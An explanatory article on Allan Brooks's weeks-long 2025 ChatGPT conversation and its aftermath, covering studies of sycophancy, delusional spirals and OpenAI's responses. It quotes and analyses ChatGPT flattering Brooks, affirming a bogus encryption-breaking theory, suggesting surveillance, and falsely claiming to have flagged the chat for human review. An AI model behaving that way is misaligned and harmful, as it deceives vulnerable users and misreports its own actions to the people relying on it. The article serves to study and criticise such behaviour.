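# Allan Brooks: the ChatGPT transcript, his campaign on chatbot harms and his lawsuit against OpenAI

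## What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks in May 2025

Allan Brooks is a former corporate recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario. In May 2025 he spent about three weeks talking with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He came to believe, wrongly, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics, that it could break the encryption that banks and governments depend on, and that he had to warn the authorities. Brooks was in his late forties, had dropped out of high school and had no training in computing. He had no history of mental illness, according to CP24 (2025), a Toronto news channel.

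The case is well known because Brooks kept the transcript and let others read it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times published a reconstruction of the conversation in August 2025, which Longreads (2025) recommended and many later accounts rely on. Futurism, summarising the Times, said the transcript ran to three thousand pages. Two later sources quote the messages at length and date many of them: a magazine profile in *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) and the Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* in Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI. The complaint reproduces several messages with their time stamps. These are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but the lawyers' claims about OpenAI's motives are allegations.

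ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that produces a likely continuation of the text it receives. That text includes earlier messages in the conversation, so a user's mistaken idea influences later answers. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"* that developers also train the model on human feedback, which tends to reward agreeable answers. This results in sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users even when they are wrong. Brooks was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn an especially flattering update to it about a week before his conversation began. In April 2025, OpenAI had also expanded ChatGPT's memory feature, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones. Brooks had used ChatGPT for about two years but did not know about the expansion.

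Canadian Lawyer (2025) reports that Brooks wrote about 90,000 words to ChatGPT, and CP24 reports that ChatGPT wrote over a million in reply, which is more than eleven words for each of his. The exchange took 300 hours, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

Sources disagree about how long the exchange lasted. Milton gives 19 days, the complaint gives 21 days in one paragraph and four weeks in another, the BC Schizophrenia Society (2026) gives three and a half weeks, and The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* gives 30 days. The dated events run from 6 May to 24 May, which is 19 days counting both ends, so "three weeks" is a fair rounding. The longer figures may include the aftermath. The figure of 300 hours is probably rough too, since over 19 days it would mean nearly 16 hours a day for a man who still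 had a job.

### From pi to a patent, 6 to 8 May

On 6 May, after watching a video about pi with his son, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the term simply. ChatGPT gave the standard definition, the distance around a circle divided by the distance across it, and offered a diagram. Brooks then asked what mathematicians are finding when they find more digits, and whether nature contains any perfect circles. After that, he remarked that the whole thing seemed to him "a 2D approach to a 4D world".

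ChatGPT called the remark incredibly insightful. It was a passing thought, and mathematicians have worked in four or more dimensions since the nineteenth century, but the praise encouraged him to go on. He wondered whether numbers might change over time and acquire new properties. "You've just pierced the veil," ChatGPT answered, and told him he was putting into words what the most advanced thinkers in physics and philosophy were only starting to whisper. By Milton's count, this came 36 messages after the question about pi.

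The Hustle reports that Brooks first had doubts eight hours in, when he asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion and whether he sounded crazy or delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," ChatGPT replied, and it suggested that he write a manifesto. When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT pointed to Leonardo da Vinci, who had no formal education. In Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), Brooks recalled ChatGPT telling him that his lack of schooling gave him a "unique perspective". He also sent screenshots to four old friends, who liked the idea, which encouraged him.

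Brooks soon asked ChatGPT to help name the theory, because "temporal math" was too close to a term already in use. They settled on "chronoarithmics", which was meant to suggest numbers interacting with time. Some days later Brooks mistyped it as "chromoarithmics", and Futurism noted that ChatGPT adopted the misspelling without comment.

ChatGPT next proposed testing the theory on the knapsack problem, which involves choosing from items of different weights and values to get the highest total value in a bag that can carry only so much. The problem matters for loading cargo and allocating resources, and in 2025 no one knew a method that was fast in every case. ChatGPT suggested letting the weights and values change over time. It wrote Python code and walked Brooks through running it on the website Google Colab, though he had no idea what the code did. His laptop worked on it for hours, and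 while he waited, ChatGPT told him that the theory might also explain consciousness and time travel.

By the evening of 8 May, ChatGPT was telling Brooks that the framework was worth patenting and that he could license it to technology companies and universities. He planned to post an application the following Monday. When he asked what else the mathematics could do, ChatGPT answered, "Cryptography." It also recommended a paid subscription, saying they could then work "almost like lab partners", and Brooks bought one.

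### The claim to have broken encryption

In the next few days, ChatGPT told Brooks that his theory had defeated working encryption. It must have done so before three in the morning on 13 May, because in a message from that hour it credited him with having cracked 1024-bit keys. Brooks had just asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop, so that the discovery existed only inside their conversation.

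ChatGPT wrote that it was not role-playing, that Brooks was not hallucinating, and that he was "deep in the woods of something real." It relied mainly on the code, arguing that he had built systems that ran, that he had fixed their errors himself, and that the programs would still work outside the chat.

The argument fails because a program that runs shows only that the computer could carry out its instructions. A one-line program that prints "key broken" also runs, and the effort spent debugging a program is not evidence that its method works. A proper test would have required someone else to create a key pair, keep the private key, and hand over the public key to see whether the method could recover the private one. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT devised the method, wrote the code and interpreted the output, and Brooks could not check any of them.

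The mathematics had the same gap. A new theory of numbers has to define its numbers and how to add and multiply them, and it has to have consequences that other people can verify. "Numbers change over time" does none of this. If it means that quantities vary, mathematics has had functions of time for centuries. If it means that the number three may turn into something else, then no calculation has a settled answer and nobody can prove anything, including that a code is broken. Letting the weights and values in a knapsack problem change over time doesn't make it easier, because the ordinary problem is the special case in which they stay constant, and a fast method for all changing knapsacks would have to solve that too. StationLM's *Galaxy Brain*, a summary of a podcast interview with Hill, lists the mathematician Terence Tao as having found the claims nonsensical. That is a thin source, but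 these objections don't depend on it.

### Warnings and surveillance, 15 to 17 May

ChatGPT told Brooks that everyone relies on digital security and that he had just shown it could be broken. It urged him to alert government agencies. On 15 May, nine days after the question about pi, he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies, enclosing disclosure documents that ChatGPT had prepared. He used LinkedIn and his experience as a recruiter to reach cryptographers across North America. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he described himself on his profile as an independent researcher so that they would take him seriously.

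One of these messages said that his system had breached the post-quantum standards, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Keys of 1,024 bits usually belong to an older kind of encryption based on different mathematics. So within two days, the supposed breakthrough had spread from one kind of encryption to another, with no new result to explain it.

Almost nobody answered. One cryptography expert replied after two days and sent Brooks some puzzles to crack with his theory, which no outsider had tested. The expert then stopped writing back.

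Brooks worried about what he had set off by revealing the theory. On 17 May ChatGPT told him that "passive surveillance" by at least one national security agency was "now probable", though it had no way of knowing this. Brooks began looking through the curtains before he went out, expecting a black van. ChatGPT also told him that he had a "moral obligation" to press harder, and it explained the lack of replies to his emails as a sign of how serious the discoveries were. By that reasoning, either a reply or silence would have confirmed the theory. The silence was not evidence of surveillance, because an agency could ignore a strange email from a member of the public whether or not it was watching him.

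### The brother's concern and the fifty assurances

Brooks still did not fully trust what he was reading, so he took the theory to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and got an enthusiastic answer. He then asked ChatGPT whether it realised what a "hype man" it had become. "Guilty as charged, Captain," it replied. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites Brooks as someone who came to suspect sycophancy but remained in a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which user and chatbot build up a false belief by reinforcing each other. By 18 May the spiral included beliefs about ChatGPT itself. Brooks asked whether it was now self-aware, and it answered that it was not, in the human sense, but that with him it was the closest to sentience it had ever been. He came to believe that their mathematics had caused this.

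The plainest warning came from Brooks's brother, who thought he was in some sort of mania, with delusions of grandeur. Brooks told ChatGPT this on 19 May and said he was playing the matter down to his brother. In a long reply, ChatGPT acknowledged that the situation looked wild from outside and that Brooks had barely slept for days, then listed reasons why he was not deluded, including that he had constantly questioned himself and had asked for expert review. "This isn't delusion. This is discovery," it wrote. It said his brother did not need to believe him, and offered to write a simplified version of the story for him. ChatGPT had answered Brooks's doubts with reassurance for two weeks and now cited them as proof of his good judgment, and Brooks trusted its reply over his brother.

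According to the complaint, Brooks asked for a reality check more than fifty times. Jutla and colleagues quote ChatGPT's reply when he asked whether it was just hyping him up: it said it was only "reflecting the actual scope" of what he had built. Simple arithmetic shows why fifty such answers are not strong evidence that he was right.

The weight of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. Updating a belief means multiplying its odds by that ratio. If Brooks had started by giving his theory one chance in a thousand, its odds would have been 1 to 999. When a knowledgeable friend says "it is real" of nine in ten sound theories and one in ten unsound ones, that answer has a ratio of 9. Five such friends who independently said yes would multiply the odds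 by 59,049, raising the probability above 98 percent. A source that says "it is real" whether or not the theory is sound has a ratio of 1, so fifty assurances from it would leave the odds at 1 to 999.

On this account, Brooks's mistake was to take ChatGPT's answers for honest reports. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who started out undecided and made the same mistake, but otherwise reasoned perfectly. When the simulated chatbot flattered them at every turn, its answers carried no information about the world, and half of the users ended up at least 99 percent sure of something false.

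### The two Gemini checks and the end, 24 May

In the last days ChatGPT moved on to aliens. Milton dates the start of this to the eighteenth day after the first question, which would be 24 May and leaves little time for what followed. ChatGPT suggested running chronoarithmics on radio signals from deep space, said it had decoded one, and told Brooks to write to astronomers. None of them answered. Brooks could see why a famous astronomer might ignore him, but it bothered him that dozens of junior researchers had also not responded to a supposed message from another civilisation.

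On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini. The first time he consulted Gemini, it had answered that if chronoarithmics were viable he would be a modern Einstein, with a mind "almost unprecedented in human history". That left open whether the theory was viable, but Brooks read the answer as support, and ChatGPT agreed with every word of it. Shorter accounts of the case mention only the 24 May check, which makes it sound as though a second chatbot was all he had needed.

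Brooks had since realised that his first prompts were leading, so this time he asked Gemini a hypothetical question. If someone had devised a framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with record efficiency, how likely was it to be wrong? Gemini rated the chance of a real discovery "extremely low (approaching 0%)". It wrote that the other chatbot had probably not understood the problem and was mirroring its user's excitement. When Brooks asked about the benchmarks that ChatGPT said it had run, Gemini answered that those were false too.

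The same product had given him opposite impressions within about a week. The wording had changed from inviting admiration for the theory to requesting the odds against it, and the new chat did not carry over the earlier enthusiasm. Either change could have made the difference, and one trial of each kind is too few to show how much each contributed. Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, told the Times that chatbots deep in a long conversation can have trouble recognising that it has wandered into absurdity, as Longreads relates. Asking a second chatbot was clearly not a safeguard in itself.

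Brooks took Gemini's answer back to ChatGPT, which defended the theory. He relayed messages between the two chatbots for about half an hour, until ChatGPT stopped defending it. ChatGPT apologised, said he had been right to challenge it, and wrote that it had "reinforced a narrative that felt airtight". Late that evening it told him that all of it had been "just words". When he demanded that it report itself to OpenAI, it falsely said it had.

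These messages are weaker evidence than the complaint suggests when it presents them as an acknowledgment of manipulation. By then Brooks believed that ChatGPT had deceived him and was telling it so. It agreed as fluently and at as much length as it had earlier agreed that he was a genius.

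## What the transcript shows about sycophancy

The quoted messages show that ChatGPT flattered Brooks, but they don't show how often. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years before leaving in late 2024, tried to measure this. He got the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis, *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, in his newsletter in October 2025.

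### Adler's count

Adler used classifiers, automatic tests that each mark whether a message shows a given trait. They came from a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) announced the project on 21 March, about six weeks before Brooks asked about pi.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) explains how the classifiers work. Each one is a question for a language model about a chatbot's message, such as whether it claims sentience or calls the user by a pet name. The model reads the message, with earlier ones for context, and answers yes, no or unsure. OpenAI's researchers wrote a first set of 25 classifiers and then a larger set of 53. Adler's four traits are not among the first 25, so they probably come from the larger set.

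In one conversation of more than 200 ChatGPT messages, Adler got these results:

| Trait | Share of ChatGPT's messages |
|---|---|
| Affirms the user's uniqueness | 90.9% |
| Unwavering agreement | 85.9% |
| Over-validation | 83.2% |
| Constant positivity | 81.8% |

At least 41.8 percent of the messages showed all four traits, because the shares of messages without each trait add up to 58.2 percent.

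Adler chose this conversation, and the rates vary across Brooks's conversations, so 85.9 percent can't be taken as the rate for the whole transcript. Adler also applied the classifiers to a single conversation, but Phang and colleagues designed them to produce descriptive statistics about many users. They expected some misclassification and did not regard the results as a precise account of any one conversation.

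The error rate of the classifier for unwavering agreement is unknown, and it could matter a great deal. If the classifier catches every real case but also wrongly marks 30 percent of the messages that lack the trait, a reading of 85.9 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 80 percent. But if ChatGPT's everyday cheerfulness is enough to trigger the classifier, so that it wrongly marks 80 percent of those messages, the true rate would be only about 30 percent. Adler gave no figures for an ordinary conversation. Running the same tests on a few hundred chats about recipes or spreadsheets would show how much of the result is ChatGPT's usual manner.

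The quoted messages leave little doubt that ChatGPT was agreeing with Brooks far too much, and the count is evidence that software could have detected this. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers able to detect the over-validation, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Zeff (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, writes more cautiously that it was unclear whether OpenAI was running such classifiers at the time. The company had called the MIT project a first step and had not committed to using the tools.

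Scale was probably not the obstacle, since Phang and colleagues had already run about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations. But a classifier that also flagged most ordinary chats would be useless as a warning, so Adler's criticism depends partly on a comparison with ordinary chats, which he didn't make.

Anthropic's 2026 figures for sycophancy in Claude, 9 percent overall and 38 percent on spirituality, look much lower than Adler's for ChatGPT, but the two sets can't be compared directly because the measures differ. Adler scored four traits, message by message, in a conversation he already knew had gone wrong. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. In a post that Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Comparing Anthropic's figures with each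 other is more useful. The rate on spirituality is about four times the overall rate, which suggests that flattery depends heavily on the subject and that an overall average can hide the conversations where it does most harm.

### The false reports to OpenAI

The end of the transcript disturbed Adler most. By then Brooks had stopped believing in the theory, and he told ChatGPT that someone had to tell OpenAI what had happened. ChatGPT answered that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, it said yes and added that his distress had automatically set off a critical moderation flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later Brooks asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT wrote that the conversation was now "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

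ChatGPT had made this up. It cannot start a human review, and as Futurism points out, it has no access to the system that flags conversations to OpenAI, so it could not check whether an automatic flag existed. Its claims were so insistent that Adler, despite his years at the company, began to wonder whether OpenAI had added the ability after he left. He asked OpenAI, which confirmed that ChatGPT could not do this.

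These messages matter because they came after ChatGPT had given up the mathematics. ChatGPT told Brooks he had what he asked for, and when he doubted this, it gave him more detail but no evidence. It had responded to his doubts about the theory in the same way. A test for flattery could easily miss this behavior, because a false statement about a moderation flag need not praise anyone.

### What the experts told the Times

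The New York Times showed parts of the conversation to outside experts. Nolan reports that Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, thought the model was working very hard to agree with Brooks. Amanda Askell instead emphasized the length of the conversation.

Both explanations fit parts of the transcript. ChatGPT called Brooks's remark about a "4D world" incredibly insightful almost at once, long before the conversation's length could have weakened any safeguard, which supports Toner's explanation. Askell's explanation fits the later messages better, when each new claim rested on hundreds of earlier ones that ChatGPT had already endorsed. A direct test would be to give GPT-4o the finished theory in an empty chat, in the same words Brooks used on day ten. If it still praised the theory, the conversation's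 length could not be the main cause.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Adler's count covers one man, while *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers logs from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some answered the researchers' survey, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, the support and advocacy group where Brooks works. The researchers keep the participants anonymous, but thank Brooks, among others, for connecting them with participants.

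The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. After reading samples, they drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. A version of Google's Gemini then scored every message from 0 to 10 on the codes that applied to it, and for most codes the researchers counted a score of 7 or more as a match.

A paper on 19 chatbot users found markers of sycophancy in more than 70 percent of chatbot messages, averaged across participants, though elsewhere it puts the share above 80 percent. Chatbots told the user that the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5 percent of chatbot messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent. Nine of the 19 users developed new pseudoscientific theories, and 15.5 percent of users' messages showed delusional thinking.

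After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Conversations also tended to run longer after claims of grand significance. These are correlations, so such messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may prompt the chatbot to send more of them.

The logs also included 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 percent of these cases and encouraged or enabled it in 9.9 percent.

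Moore and colleagues, unlike Adler, measured their tool's errors, which were large. In 280 randomly drawn messages, each checked for one code, Gemini marked 49 as matches. Human readers confirmed only 19 and found six that Gemini had missed. In that sample, Gemini marked about twice as many matches as the readers did, although its accuracy varied a lot from code to code. Their definition of sycophancy is also broader than Adler's, because it includes restating what the user has just said, which an assistant might do without being sycophantic.

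The choice of participants limits the study further. Many belonged to a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The researchers left out logs that showed no delusions, so the 19 logs can't be used to estimate how common delusions are among users. Three participants supplied 57 percent of the messages. The study shows that heavy flattery was common among people who ended up in a delusional spiral. Finding out whether flattery makes a spiral more likely would require studying people who received as much of it and came to no harm.

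### Misalignment or a product fault

Misalignment is a gap between how an AI system behaves and what its developers or users intend. *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats cases like Brooks's as an early example. It asks the reader to imagine a man named John who agrees that inflaming psychosis is bad but keeps doing it. John's correct answers about ethics would be no reason to trust him with power. The supplement argues that a chatbot deserves the same distrust if it can explain how to treat a deluded person but then encourages one. This argument doesn't require the chatbot to have a long-term plan to make people psychotic, only to behave in ways that regularly push them towards psychosis, even when harm is clearly likely.

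At the end of Brooks's transcript, ChatGPT apologised and described its fault fairly, then falsely told him that it had made a report. Agreeableness alone could have produced both the apology and the false claim.

*On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes "ChatGPT psychosis" as an extension of the known problem of sycophancy and points to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw. It also warns of a moral panic, arguing that newspapers, campaigners for a pause in AI development and therapists worried about their jobs all have reasons to spread frightening stories. Those motives are a good reason to check the stories, but they don't discredit a transcript that anyone with access can read.

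If an update can make a chatbot more flattering and a company can withdraw it, sycophancy looks like a defect that engineers can repair. Some evidence supports this. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested several chatbots with an invented user who had symptoms of psychosis. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model held back.

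Other evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI had already withdrawn the flattering update when Brooks began his conversation, so that fix was not enough. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusions in logs from GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, though they had too little data to compare the two models. Simulations may also miss what happens in real use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit, points out that researchers almost never test the chat apps people actually use. Its 20-turn conversations were also much shorter than Brooks's, which lasted three weeks.

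Adler's position falls between the two. He told Nolan that the problems are not intrinsic to AI and that companies could solve them, but also that the delusions are too common and too patterned to be a glitch. Under the definition above, the product fault was also misalignment if OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to convince Brooks of nonsense, however ordinary the cause. A single transcript from 2025 can't settle the real disagreement, which is about future systems. Those who stress misalignment expect the same training methods to leave similar gaps in more powerful systems, where a later correction may come too late.

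### What "AI psychosis" means

Critics of the misalignment argument often object that these users were about to break down anyway. Supporters of the argument reply that this is irrelevant, because they are judging how the chatbot behaves toward a person in trouble, whatever caused the trouble. That reply is fair in the dispute about misalignment, but it doesn't settle how chatbots affect people's minds.

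"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a clinical diagnosis. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* applies it both to people who develop delusions during heavy chatbot use and to people whose existing delusions deepen. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis* asks whether chatbots drive people mad or catch the attention of people who were already ill, and the label covers both cases. Moore and colleagues prefer the term "AI delusions", which names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

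Psychiatrists at Columbia University told Columbia Magazine that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspected that the reported cases involved people already close to serious mental illness, and they lean toward the view that chatbots worsen an existing risk. Some cases must be coincidence. More than a million people worldwide, roughly one in 8,000, develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year. ChatGPT had nearly 200 million daily users in August 2025. At the worldwide rate, about 25,000 of them would fall ill in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of those people would have long, strange conversations with ChatGPT.

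Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist who has published a case report of new psychosis associated with a chatbot, thinks that people with no earlier problems can also get into trouble. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, he describes the typical pattern as hours and hours of use, often in place of human company, sleep or even food. Sleep loss and isolation could do damage of their own, which makes the cause harder to identify. Dohnány and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which the chatbot's tendencies and the user's biases reinforce each other, the false belief strengthens, and the user withdraws from other people. Their simulation shows that the loop could work but not how often it happens. They expect it mainly in vulnerable users.

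Clinical data can't yet settle whether chatbots can make well people ill. Moore and colleagues cite a 2026 review of psychiatric case notes, in which Olsen and two co-authors found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. All of them were already patients with mental illness, so the review supports the idea that chatbots can make an illness worse. Its design made it impossible to identify people who were well until they started using a chatbot.

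Brooks had no psychiatric history, so OpenAI would have missed him if it had screened its users for past diagnoses. But the lack of a diagnosis doesn't prove that he wasn't vulnerable, since everyone who has a first psychotic episode lacks an earlier diagnosis of psychosis. It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from ChatGPT's messages and how much from the long hours and lost sleep that came with them.

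"Psychosis" also may not be the right word for what happened to him. The standard American diagnostic manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Brooks discounted his brother's warning and the experts' silence, but he also kept asking whether the theory was real, and he gave it up within hours of Gemini's second answer. This looks more like misplaced trust in ChatGPT, which kept endorsing the theory, than like a fixed belief.

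The transcript is much better evidence of where Brooks's particular beliefs came from. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes a pattern in which the user presents a strange idea and the chatbot affirms it, sometimes helping to build on it. ChatGPT developed much of Brooks's idea, including the turn to cryptography and the search for alien signals. Even if a hidden vulnerability made him easy to persuade, it would not explain why he wrote to the National Security Agency about encryption.

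## How OpenAI responded

ChatGPT had never reported the conversation to OpenAI, so Brooks had to complain to the company himself.

### The replies to Brooks

Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered the full transcript and warned that other users might not get out in time. According to Adler, who published parts of the correspondence, Brooks said ChatGPT had told him the world's fate was in his hands, advised him to contact the NSA, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield.

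After Brooks exchanged messages with an automated screener, OpenAI told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and the memories it kept about him. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the safety or legal team. OpenAI then explained that chatbots can hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, and encouraged him to give incorrect answers a thumbs-down, which would not have helped during the three weeks when he believed them.

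Eventually a support agent acknowledged the psychological impact and ChatGPT's part in reinforcing a false story. The agent wrote in an email that the case "highlights a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement". Milton notes that the email seemed to come from a person but included no surname. The admission was direct but limited, because the agent did not name the safeguards that had failed, and the published passages don't show that anyone at OpenAI had read the transcript.

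The company was vaguer in public. The Times sent it parts of the conversation before publishing in August 2025, and a spokesperson replied that OpenAI was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right", according to DT Next's reprint, *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. Role play describes the case poorly, since Brooks had asked ChatGPT whether it was role-playing and it had told him no. In October a spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress.

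Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that when conversations go down a rabbit hole, the company tries to cut them off or suggest that the user think about something else. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript for the Times, saw no sign of this.

### The April update and the version that replaced it

OpenAI had dealt with a public failure over sycophancy just before Brooks asked about pi. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. A model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals measure accuracy or safety, and others measure whether users like the answer. For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI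 believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the primary signal and 4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If only the primary signal counts, training favors the honest answer. If user approval makes up 40 percent of the total, the honest answer gets 6.4 and the flattering one 7.2, so training favors flattery.

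*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In trials, users preferred a new version of ChatGPT, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. OpenAI went with the user data. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that could have settled the disagreement, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

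OpenAI finished releasing HH on 25 April. Users immediately complained about its absurd flattery, and on 28 April the company began withdrawing it, which took about a day. HH was gone a week before Brooks first asked about pi, so it cannot have caused his spiral.

OpenAI replaced it with an earlier release from March, known internally as GG, and told users that GG's responses were more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GG was probably the version that Brooks used.

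This makes the thumbs-up signal a poor explanation for Brooks's case, since OpenAI had introduced it with HH and GG presumably flattered him without it. The lack of a sycophancy test matters more, because OpenAI could see from complaints that HH was worse than GG but had no established measure of how much sycophancy remained once HH was gone. On 8 May, the day ChatGPT told Brooks that his framework was worth patenting, Adler raised the same doubt in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. It also asked how the company had informed users who had received the flattering answers.

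Other companies' models also had this fault. The Times gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts from Brooks's conversation and had them write the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. Because each excerpt included ChatGPT's earlier messages, the test shows that other models would have continued the spiral but not whether they would have started it.

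### Changes from August to October 2025

OpenAI had some warning before Brooks's case. In March 2025, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

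The first changes that bear on Brooks's case came on 4 August. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI conceded that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was developing tools to detect distress. It also introduced break reminders, pop-ups that appear during long sessions and ask whether this is a good time to stop. One of the buttons is labelled "Keep chatting". These reminders might help someone who has lost track of time, but Brooks thought he was averting a disaster and had already dismissed a much stronger warning from his brother.

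GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model later that week. OpenAI had trained it to be less sycophantic and reported that the model gave over 25 percent fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies.

That figure comes from *Helping people when they need it most*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2025. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company that same month. OpenAI acknowledged in the paper that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that parts of the safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. This agrees with what Askell told the Times about long conversations.

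In the same post, OpenAI described a user who has not slept for two nights and happily says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. OpenAI said ChatGPT might miss the danger and encourage him, and promised an update that would bring such a person back to reality. Of the planned measures, this was the closest to what Brooks had needed, since he too had been excited and short of sleep, and had seldom sounded as if he was asking for help.

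On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI released the promised update to GPT-5 on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

### The October figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025, estimated that 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Michigan Public noted that NPR could not verify the figure.

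The estimate of 560,000 is rough because the signs are so rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of those cases would be false. Missed cases would make the true number higher. OpenAI acknowledged both kinds of error and warned that its estimates might change materially. The figure also doesn't measure how many of these people were ill before they used ChatGPT.

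Brooks might not have been counted in OpenAI's 0.07 percent, which the company described as possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI classed isolated delusions as a less severe signal, and most of his messages were eager questions about mathematics. According to the Times, ChatGPT recognised his distress only after his belief had collapsed and he told it that his mental health was "2000x worse".

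OpenAI's best-known claim was that the update had cut undesired responses by 65 to 80 percent. That figure compared the update with the 15 August version of GPT-5, not with GPT-4o, the model Brooks had used. Clinicians who rated 677 responses to difficult mental health conversations found 39 percent fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

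The most dramatic improvement came in an automated test, where the share of acceptable responses rose from 27 percent for the August GPT-5 to 92 percent for the newer model. But the OpenAI addendum explains that the company built its new tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong. The old model was therefore bound to score badly, and part of the gain reflects how OpenAI chose the questions.

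In November, Georgetown Law (2025) criticised the company for choosing its own measures, explaining little about its methods and not committing to regular updates. OpenAI had warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones, and its published figures already don't match. If GPT-5 gave 25 percent fewer bad responses than GPT-4o in August, and the October update removed 65 percent of the rest, the total reduction should be about 74 percent, but the clinicians found 39 percent. Both results could be right, since they come from different conversations and standards, but nobody can combine them to track progress.

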